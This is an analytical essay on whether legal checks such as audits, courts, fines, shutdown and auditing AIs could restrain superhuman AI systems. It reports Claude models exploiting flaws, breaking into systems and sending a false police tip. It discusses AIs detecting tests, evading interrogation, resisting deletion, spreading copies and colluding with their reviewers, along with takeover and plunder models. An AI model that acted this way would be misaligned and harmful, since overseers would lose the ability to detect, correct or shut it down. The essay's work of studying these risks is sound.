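Large human frauds need accomplices, who may talk. A superhuman system could instead use copies of itself to forge the financial statements and answer the auditor's questions. If no copy would ever disclose the fraud, using more copies or continuing for more years would not make a leak from one of them more likely.

Investigators with access to the software can also do something they can't do with a human suspect, which is put the same question to a thousand fresh copies, none of which remembers an earlier interview. A system only slightly cleverer than its questioners would probably contradict itself eventually, but a much cleverer one might recognise the interrogation and give the same false answer every time, without the copies conferring. Kolt notes that current AI agents can often tell when they are being tested and behave differently, much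 as Volkswagen's software did in laboratory emissions tests.

Speed makes the cognitive gap harder to manage. If a system thinks 50 times as fast as a person, a six-month investigation gives it the equivalent of 25 years to plan its response, and an annual audit would be like auditing a human firm once every 50 years.

But thinking faster does not make a bank open earlier or a factory go up sooner. A court can freeze the company's accounts on first suspicion and investigate afterwards, which leaves the system with no money to use, however fast it thinks. The €50 million also has to come from a lender, whose own books will show the loan unless the system can alter those too.

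### Proof, and the persuasion of judges

Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand how a machine reached a decision. Its reasoning is *opaque* if they cannot see it, and *incomprehensible* if they could see every step and still not follow it. Better tools for inspecting AI systems can reveal hidden reasoning, but they cannot make incomprehensible reasoning understandable. *State v. Loomis* (2016) involved opaque reasoning. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the predictions of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its developer kept the workings secret. The court required warnings about the program's limitations. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so an expert could have understood it if the developer had disclosed it.

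A court can often rule on what a superhuman system did without following its reasoning, because the court only has to establish what happened. For example, it can find that a company hid a loan without understanding why the system arranged it. Reasoning that nobody can follow is a bigger problem when guilt depends on purpose. Anti-abuse rules in tax law work against clever humans because a judge can ask why a company did a deal. If a superhuman system moved the company's laboratory abroad, nobody might be able to follow its real reason, and the system might give a simpler, more respectable one instead.

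A superhuman system might also be very persuasive. In the earlier example of a company facing a €50 million fine, imperfect detection and ordinary court errors cut the effective penalty to €9.75 million. If more persuasive arguments raised wrongful acquittals from 25% to 85%, the effective penalty would fall to €0.75 million. Extra judges would help little if they all heard the same misleading argument.

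The system could begin making its case long before a trial by talking separately with every inspector and legislator and tailoring its arguments to each. Human lobbyists do this too, but they have time to reach only some of them. Nobody knows how much more persuasive than a human a machine could become, and people can refuse to listen to someone they distrust. Courts already restrict who may speak to a jury and what the jury may hear. A judge could go further and decide the case on bank records alone, but that would mean ignoring some complicated but true explanations.

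### Fines and prison for software

Kolt discusses theories that people obey the law to avoid punishment. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, for example, advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what will happen to him. The economic theory of deterrence assumes much the same. But a fine deters an AI system only if the system wants money or something money can buy, and its motives may be so unlike those of people and companies that Kolt doubts whether threats would work at all.

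Prison would deter a superhuman system even less, because confining one copy would barely affect its plans if a thousand others kept running. Deleting every copy could matter to any system with a long-term goal, since it could not pursue the goal afterwards. Because deletion is the threat most likely to deter the system, it would also have a strong reason to make deletion impossible, and would work harder to escape this threat than any other.

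Punishment can also prevent harm without deterring anyone, by taking away the offender's ability to cause it. A burglar in prison can't break into houses even if he doesn't mind being there, and a system that officials have switched off can't hide loans. Officials don't need to understand how the system thinks to switch it off. They only need control of the machines it runs on. Kornbluh reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) that two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, want a law that would make the biggest AI companies maintain a reliable way to shut down their strongest systems. Kolt expects developers to be reluctant to build in sanctions that could lose them business.

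Enforcement becomes much harder once copies of a system spread. If a system runs in 100 data centres and officials have an independent 99% chance of stopping it in each one, their chance of stopping it everywhere is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. One surviving copy could then make more, which a human fugitive cannot do. However, a data centre is a large building that uses a lot of electricity, so a system that needs thousands of specialised chips would be hard to hide.

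Courts and regulators can still fine the company, up to the value of what it owns. Compulsory insurance would normally cover larger losses. But Anthropic warned in the October 2026 prospectus for its public share offering that a catastrophic AI incident might be too big for "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

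### AI as a user and maker of law

A superhuman system would use the law as well as obey or break it. In Kolt's example, a start-up founder hands the company's work to three AI agents: one gathers market data, one designs a product and one prepares a pitch to investors. The agents are *subjects* of law in practice, because they may break a website's terms of service, infringe a patent or mislead an investor. They become *users* of law when they buy data under a contract or want to sue a supplier who fails to deliver it. They can't sue in their own names, but they could ask a person to act for them, and some websites already let AI agents hire people.

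A clever user could turn legal procedure against the institutions meant to check the system. If the system could prepare a plausible lawsuit for a few euros, the user could file thousands, and a regulator's lawyers would have to answer each one.

AI systems are also starting to write law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a ChatGPT-written law on water meters, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations with AI. This could undermine a legal check at its first step, because a system could write the rules meant to constrain it. Kolt suggests that a system might write lenient rules on cryptocurrency to clear the way for its own transactions. Legislators who could not follow a long draft might pass such rules.

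Since only a few companies make the best models, the same model might help write a law, advise the company that has to obey it, and draft the judge's opinion. An error or bias in that model could affect all three. Kolt also worries that if machines made law at their own speed, rules might change before people had learned them, or require precautions that no human could take. Flawless enforcement would not obviously be an improvement, since it would punish every trivial offence and leave no room for civil disobedience.

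Kolt admits that much of this is familiar. Corporations and governments have been more capable than individual people for centuries, and the law has had mixed success in dealing with them. Corporations also lobby for loopholes in the rules that govern them, but people write their drafts, so other people can usually understand the text.

### Rost's six conditions

Governments might also give a superhuman system authority openly. Rost imagines one with a limited public task, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. Rost considers six conditions necessary for acceptable authority and asks whether the system could meet all of them.

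| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure, needs new theory |
| Accountability | The authority discloses what it does, answers for it and faces consequences | Failure that better technology might cure |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the authority or shut it down | Failure that better technology might cure |
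| Non-domination | Nobody has uncontrolled power over others, even if they use it kindly | Structural failure, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The authority does only what lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure, better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if the authority fails | Structural failure, better institutions might help |

A failure is structural if it would remain no matter how engineers built the system. Subsidiarity fails because a system that is better at everything can always show that it would handle the next problem better too. Legislatures might hand over more tasks one at a time, each by a proper vote. In a pandemic, the system might exceed its powers, do well and receive approval afterwards. It could also argue that its own field overlaps with others. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system.

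Rost's discussion of accountability matters most for legal checks, although accountability is not among the four structural failures. Accountability has three parts. A central bank, for example, publishes the minutes of its meetings (transparency), its governor answers questions from parliament (answerability), and politicians can replace the governor (the power to sanction). If the minutes are uninformative, members of parliament can still ask hard questions. But all three parts need an overseer who can judge the bank's conduct, so they all fail if a radical gap destroys that ability.

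Suppose each of three safeguards has a 20% chance of missing an abuse. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If they all depend on the same judgement, which is wrong 20% of the time, all three miss it 20% of the time, and the overseer is no better protected than with one safeguard, despite appearing to have three.

Rost slightly overstates this for sanctions. A parliament that cannot judge the system can still dismiss it by letting its mandate expire. But the parliament would be as likely to dismiss a good system as a bad one, so the threat of dismissal would give the system no reason to behave well. Fines fail to deter for the same reason when courts convict the guilty and the innocent equally often.

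A reader might object that these conditions come from democratic theory, so a machine nobody can understand was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results. For example, central banks largely pass on accountability, while the use of COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy. This is a fair answer to the charge that nothing could pass. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, because Rost's definition of a radical gap already implies some damage, though not that several safeguards would fail at once.

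Only part of this applies to a system that people merely want to restrain. A furniture company owes the public honest accounts, but it does not have to justify every decision to every citizen or leave work to lower levels of government. Accountability and corrigibility apply in full, because a regulator also needs information, explanations and a penalty that works. Restraint is easier in that nobody has a duty to obey the company's system, but harder in that a regulator can't assume, as Rost does, that the system is trying to do what the public wants.

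### What outsiders can see at Anthropic

No existing AI system exceeds people at nearly everything, but today's models already put some strain on the people who check them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude models on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on what it could fetch. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

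Fortune reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anyone who read the tip alongside Claude's instructions could have seen that something had gone wrong, so the delay had nothing to do with superior intelligence.

Reviewing every record of an AI system's behaviour is difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. A request from METR, a non-profit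 organisation that evaluates AI models, helped to expose the fourth in August. While gathering transcripts for METR, which had not yet read any, staff came across some that the search had missed, including the fourth case, which dated from January.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no further cases as serious as the four. Reviewing the 9.2 million at five minutes each would have taken one person about 380 working years. At this scale, people already depend on AI to check AI systems, and they cannot be more confident in the result than they are in the AI reviewer.

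Outside testers can also catch misbehaviour directly. The British government's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute noticed this behaviour and published a report. It had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual safeguards.

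These are failures by systems that people can still understand. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The report's first supporting claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it listed was that they might have more of these capabilities than Anthropic believed. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

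METR's reassurance will therefore weaken as the models improve, unless training or monitoring also improves. The parity claim predicts this. But this is one organisation's judgement, and Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review on Anthropic's own report.

METR had much more access for two publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that models from mid-July posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations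 were unsure how to weigh it. A warning threshold is of limited use if experts with inside access can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

### Who appoints the auditor

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic could also take away any power METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks, but the comparison is weak on this point because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges's objections concern independence, staffing and authority, so they would apply even if METR understood Anthropic's models perfectly.

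Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The companies' commitments to the White House are voluntary. An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits also has the same conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had at Enron. Kornbluh describes a bill in Congress that would have the government assign testers, and a California plan for state-licensed auditors.

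Government testers are also short of money. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Congress could close that gap by spending more, but the better-paid staff would still have to deal with any gap in ability between themselves and the system they were testing.

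Anthropic has warned investors about several of these problems. Kornbluh quotes the company's statement in its prospectus that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Nolan quotes a related warning that models have become better at concealing their objectives and that Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that autonomous work could outpace the people who review it. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence that the dangers already exist.

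Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows the limits of disclosure as a check. Its cover carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. Investors have to judge the risks themselves, and those who buy shares will have little power to change the company. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the directors.

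### Gaps that open one field at a time

An AI system may overtake people in some fields years before others, and a lead in one field can be enough to defeat a legal check. Suppose each of the five steps from misconduct to an enforced sanction normally succeeds 90% of the time, but a system learns to hide money so well that detection succeeds only 5% of the time. Even if the system is no better than people at law, argument or escaping officials, the chance of an enforced sanction falls from about 59% to about 3%.

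A scheme has steps too, and it can fail because the system is bad at one of them. Suppose hiding the loan takes six tasks, and the system has a 99% chance of doing each of five without arousing suspicion. If it has only a 50% chance with the sixth, such as chatting to an auditor who knows the furniture trade, the scheme stays hidden about 48% of the time. Checkers benefit from a system's weaknesses if they can make it do the tasks it is bad at.

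Checks that rely on computer records are likely to fail early, because models are already strong at hacking and, as the attack on HAWK showed, at breaking codes. Mills reports that in one of the four break-ins at other organisations, a Claude model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed system settings. Wirecard's auditor could have exposed the fraud by writing to the bank, but a letter would not expose a system that could change the bank's records or intercept the reply.

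Physical checks should last longer. An inspector can walk through a warehouse and count the chairs, or put an instrument with no network connection in an exhaust pipe. Officials can cut the power to a building even if they can't refute the arguments of the system running inside. But these checks still depend on people, and a system that was poor at hacking but superb at persuasion might talk the inspector out of going.

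If the checks fail one at a time, regulators may be able to replace each one before the next fails. But they would first have to notice the failure, and altered records may look normal. A trusted team could test whether such changes can be detected by using the newest models to hide a payment in a set of accounts and then asking ordinary auditors to find it.

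## Whether AI could restore the balance, or choose to keep the law

Auditors who cannot find a payment that an AI model has hidden could use another model to look for it. The argument from parity depends on a superhuman system far outmatching its checkers, which it may not do if they have AI systems of their own. Even if it does, people might still be safe, because the system might have its own reasons to keep the law, or its developers might build it to obey.

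### Checkers with AI of their own

For AI to restore the balance, four things would have to be true:

1. Regulators, auditors and courts have AI systems about as capable as the systems they check.
2. Those systems report honestly what they find.
3. They do not collude with the systems they check.
4. People can act on the reports without following all the reasoning behind them.

Public bodies already use AI against human wrongdoers. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has long used software called Connect to compare tax returns with bank and property records, and in August 2025 it confirmed it also uses AI to search suspects' social media posts in criminal investigations. A month later the British government announced that it had recovered a record £480 million in fraud losses in a year, partly by using AI to match records across departments. It also announced a tool that checks draft policies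 for weaknesses fraudsters could exploit, which would help with the first step of a legal check as well as the second.

AI also helps regulated parties find loopholes. Regulators might struggle to close them any faster, because legislatures and courts would still work at human speed.

AI can also make a checker worse. In October 2025 the accounting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a review of Australia's system for penalising jobseekers. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model, and the report cited works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the errors. In June that year, Britain's audit regulator had found that the largest accounting firms were not formally measuring how automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality.

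To get systems as capable as those they check, checkers need access as well as money. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so an auditor who buys the best model on the market may still be behind. The easiest fix would be a law requiring developers to give auditors the same model they use themselves. But the checker would then be a copy of the system it checks, with the same blind spots and perhaps the same aims, so its findings would be harder to trust than those of a different model.

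### AI systems that criticise one another

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, discusses this problem under the name "AI checks and balances" in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest, some are flatterers and some are thieves. The child cannot judge a business plan, but could ask the applicants to criticise one another and then check only the basic facts.

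In the AI version, developers would reward one system for answers that people rate highly and another for finding convincing evidence that a highly rated answer is misleading. Karnofsky gives the example of software security flaws. A general-purpose system that found a flaw might keep it secret in case it became useful later. A system that earned rewards only for finding and fixing flaws would have less reason to wait, especially if other systems were searching the same code.

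Suppose that hiding a flaw is worth 10 to the checked system and that a reviewer earns 3 for reporting it. The checked system could afford to buy one reviewer's silence. If four reviewers have found the flaw, it would have to pay them at least 12 in total, which is more than the secret is worth. In general, with k reviewers who each earn r for a report, a gain of G cannot pay for everyone's silence if

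k × r > G.

This protection works only if the reward motivates the reviewers. If the reviewers are copies of the system they are checking, they might all prefer the flaw to stay hidden, and then they would keep quiet without being paid to.

Karnofsky says such checks could fail because the systems might coordinate against people, or because their arguments might become too hard for people to judge. If one adult accuses another of deceiving the child, the child may not be able to tell who is right, just as human judges of AI debates often choose the wrong answer. Karnofsky suggests using many kinds of reviewers, including deliberately limited ones, so that a dishonest system would have to deceive all of them. He also fears that methods that work on roughly human-level systems could stop working on much stronger ones without anyone noticing.

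### Price-fixing without a word

Most experiments on collusion between AI systems use simulated markets. Sellers who keep prices high face a similar problem to reviewers who keep a secret, because each could gain by defecting.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four AI sellers in a market where each unit costs 1 to make. If every seller did the best it could for itself in a single round, all four would charge about 1.33. Their combined profit would be highest if they all charged 2.05. But a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round.

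The sellers ran on the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. They could not communicate, but each saw everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds and its own short notes. Lee ran eleven combinations of models 20 times each, for 200 rounds, and measured collusion over the last 50 rounds as

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

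The result is 0% if the sellers earn only what competition would give them and 100% if they earn as much as a monopoly.

| Sellers | Collusion | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

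The GPT sellers were not competing, since in most runs their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Their prices then fell for about 30 rounds and barely changed after that, often staying close to the monopoly price.

Mixing models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion. Collusion averaged 31% in mixed markets and 40% in uniform ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A regulator that bought its reviewing systems from several companies might get more or less collusion depending on which models it combined, as the market with one seller of each kind and the market with Gemini and Claude did.

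*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how differences between AI sellers affect collusion, using sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers pursuing long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10% if one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% if one had less data about past prices. It was 36% with three sellers but only 3% with five. When one of two sellers used a model more than twice the size of the other's, the excess was still 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. A difference in ability between a checker and the system it checks may therefore do little to stop them colluding.

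How people set up the systems also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full record of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves.

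*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes an experiment closer to auditing. Pairs of AI agents had to verify each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, with a reward that favoured approving the work. They learned to approve work they had not verified, and often continued after hearing that the reward had ended. When Cahyono replaced one member of a pair and removed the reward, the new member never approved unverified work, but the remaining member sometimes still did. Wiping the agents' memories ended the collusion, as did fixing the fault that had made the rule impossible to satisfy.

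These results suggest that a regulator could take precautions such as using many reviewers, giving them different information, and erasing their memories between cases. But none of these experiments tested systems that aimed to defeat such precautions, and Lee's sellers were among the weakest models their makers offered.

### Why AIs might respect human property

Robin Hanson's case for law does not depend on people being able to check anyone. He expects superhuman robots to leave human property alone because they will need property law among themselves. Katja Grace, at first sceptical, came to find this more plausible and worked out why it might be true. The argument has four premises:

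1. There will be many superhuman systems, and none will be more powerful than all the others combined.
2. They will need law to stop them from plundering one another.
3. Seizing people's property would make that law less secure.
4. Each system would lose more from the insecurity than it gained from the plunder.

Grace thinks a stronger party's reasons for robbing one person do not apply to robbing a whole society, where every successful robbery makes the next one easier to organise.

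A simple model shows how much insecurity it would take. Suppose people own a share h of the world's wealth, and n equally rich systems own the rest. If the systems seize the human share and divide it equally, each system's wealth rises from (1 − h)/n to 1/n. Let δ be the chance that a system later loses everything because of the precedent. Plunder then pays on average if

(1 − δ) × 1/n > (1 − h)/n,

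which simplifies to δ < h. If people own 10% of everything, the systems gain by plundering them unless the precedent gives each system more than a 10% chance of being next. If people own only 1%, a chance of just over 1% is enough to deter plunder. People would therefore be in most danger while they still owned nearly everything. The model leaves out the cost of the seizure and any fall in investment afterwards, both of which would make plunder less attractive.

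Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, illustrates the argument with Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth outside federal ownership. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it all, and could easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because the seizure would destroy everyone's confidence in property. On this view, people would be safe even if their work became worthless and they lived entirely on what they owned.

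But a precedent frightens only those who think it could apply to them. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. The farmer's neighbours do not fear for their own property, because they know he distinguishes between people and hens. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours. In the model, δ would then be close to zero, and AIs would profit from plunder however little people owned. Hume similarly said that rational creatures too weak to make their resentment felt could own nothing.

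Grace also sees danger in a clear dividing line, because everyone would know in advance who will be on which side. People might be safer among a wide variety of AIs and mixtures of human and machine, and would take a great risk by giving AIs a separate legal system.

Assadi answers that people, unlike hens, can negotiate, and that human organisations of very different sophistication mostly respect each other's rights. Amazon, for example, does not seize the stock of a man who sells ice cream on the beach. This example is weak because the seller is protected by police and courts run by people much like himself, and a superhuman system would put that protection in doubt. Assadi concedes that total seizure was probably rational for the British colonists of Tasmania, who suddenly met a much less technically advanced society with no authorities they could negotiate with. The United States also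 took land from the Cherokees despite its treaties with them. Assadi argues that this harmed the United States by making other tribes less willing to trust its promises. But it did not make settlers afraid for their own farms, and Hanson's argument depends on that fear.

The sides also disagree about whether AIs would need law to deal with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that both trusted to represent their interests. People could not take part in such deals, because they could not tell whether a proposed mind was trustworthy. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. This is a fair objection to anything built from today's networks, but designers more capable than humans might avoid the problem.

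Nobody knows whether there will be many AIs of similar power. Yudkowsky and Soares think one system might gain control of the world before any rival caught up, but call this hard to predict. Assadi puts the chance of explosive self-improvement at 5 to 10%, because AI progress has also depended on growing supplies of chips and data, but this is a personal estimate based on very noisy evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city under the legal rule of mice. Its human residents have plenty of reasons to want law among themselves, but those reasons do not require them to keep obeying mice. Similarly, law could survive the arrival of superhuman systems even if the present distribution of property and power did not.

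### Giving AIs something to lose

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett proposes a deal with AIs instead of relying on the existing law. Barnett expects that some AIs will have goals of their own before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. These AIs have good reason to hide their goals or try to escape if their owners can alter or delete them at will. Letting them own property and make contracts would allow them to pursue many goals openly. For example, an AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money and buy some. At roughly human ability, it would get more paperclips that way than by fraud or violence, because those might lead people to shut it down.

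A commenter on Barnett's essay objected that letting AIs own property is like giving burglars money so that they won't break in. Whatever the law allows, an AI that wants more will look for ways to get it. For example, an AI might be able to double its wealth by starting a pandemic that killed the people it had to work with, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth would still be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now, so owning property would not deter it.

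Barnett replied that people also have conflicting aims and mostly live in peace, and cited the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties fight only when bargaining fails. The commenter answered that people keep the peace partly because nearly all of them badly want to fit in, and that an AI that bargained over a pandemic would be committing extortion. The objection is strongest for a system clever enough to escape detection, but Barnett's argument is about AIs of roughly human ability.

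Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, turn a similar proposal into a game between humanity and AIs that have conflicting goals. Each side can attack, which means trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other, or leave the other alone. The payoffs are in arbitrary units:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
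| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

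Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be deleted would burden people and give them little in return, so the AIs might not trust them to keep honouring it. Contracts benefit both sides. A company might give an AI computing time in exchange for a new vaccine, and a court could enforce the deal because the stakes would be modest. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, as Salib and Goldstein suppose, then after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

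Peace is then a stable outcome, but mutual attack is still stable, because a side that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would signal that people intend to cooperate.

They also leave out impatience, saying that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but it could mean that no number of deals was enough. If trade has a chance s of ending for good after each deal, the expected gain from trade is 3/s, which exceeds 5,000 only if s is below 0.06%. The result therefore depends on how long AIs would want human partners. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable even if AIs were better at everything.

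Their argument works only if both sides fear a fight. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more. If a superhuman system instead had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1% of resources, it could expect about 98% from fighting, and people about 1%. Both sides would still prefer a settlement to war, but only if it left people with between about 1% and 2% of resources. Hart similarly thought that the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get.

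Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail with a system so powerful that it could win a conflict with people while losing almost nothing, and that needed nothing from them. They would attach duties to AIs' rights to keep AIs from becoming that powerful. For example, AIs would not be allowed to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and might have to record how they used their computing power. Somebody would have to detect breaches of these duties, so peace would again depend on outside checks.

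These writers imagine very different populations of AIs:

| View | How many AIs | How powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Grace | Many | None stronger than all the others combined |
| Assadi | Many kinds, joining the human economy gradually | Unequal, and unable to coordinate perfectly |
| Barnett | Many | At first, not far above human level |
| Salib and Goldstein | One side acting together, perhaps a single system | Able to threaten humanity but not to defeat it cheaply |
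| Yudkowsky and Soares | Perhaps one, or several that cooperate without people | Far above human level |

If the AIs act together, Hanson's argument fails but Salib and Goldstein's may still work. Neither argument would hold for a single system that could defeat everyone else with little loss to itself.

### Building obedience in

Developers could also try to make AI systems want to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse illegal orders. An agent would serve its user loyally within the law and have "a strong motivation to obey the law". If a minister told it to plant evidence against a rival, it would refuse, as an honest clerk would. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and fear that a government staffed by them would be more prone to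 tyranny.

Earlier writers usually imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI models can now read statutes as written and look up cases, and could consult a lawyer when the law is unclear. They see their proposal as a supplement to holding owners liable for what their agents do. In government, legal immunities often protect officials and the state from such claims, so penalties after the fact are a weak safeguard.

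The proposal assumes that developers can create this motivation and that it will last. Telling a system to follow the law may not be enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which telling AI sellers not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Keppo and colleagues found that their sellers did respond to such instructions, so the evidence is mixed. Neither experiment tested a system trained to care about the law.

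People would also need to know whether the training had worked. If the system were far more capable than its inspectors, its sincerity would be as hard to check as its conduct.

Even an AI that sincerely obeyed the law could exploit loopholes if it respected only the wording of the rules, as JPMorgan's traders did. It might also obey unjust laws, which would make control of the legislature more valuable to anyone who wanted to misuse its power. O'Keefe and colleagues partly answer this by including constitutional law among the rules the AI must follow.

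Salib and Goldstein would have AIs face lawsuits and lose money or freedoms, giving them outside reasons to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the system's own disposition to keep it from breaking the law. Their proposal could make the checkers' AI systems more trustworthy, because an auditing system that cared about the law would report what it found. But it gives up the idea that outside checks are enough to restrain a superhuman system.

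Human societies also rely partly on upbringing, but they can tolerate some failures because no thief can overpower everybody else. If developers failed to make a superhuman system law-abiding, people might not be able to correct the mistake.
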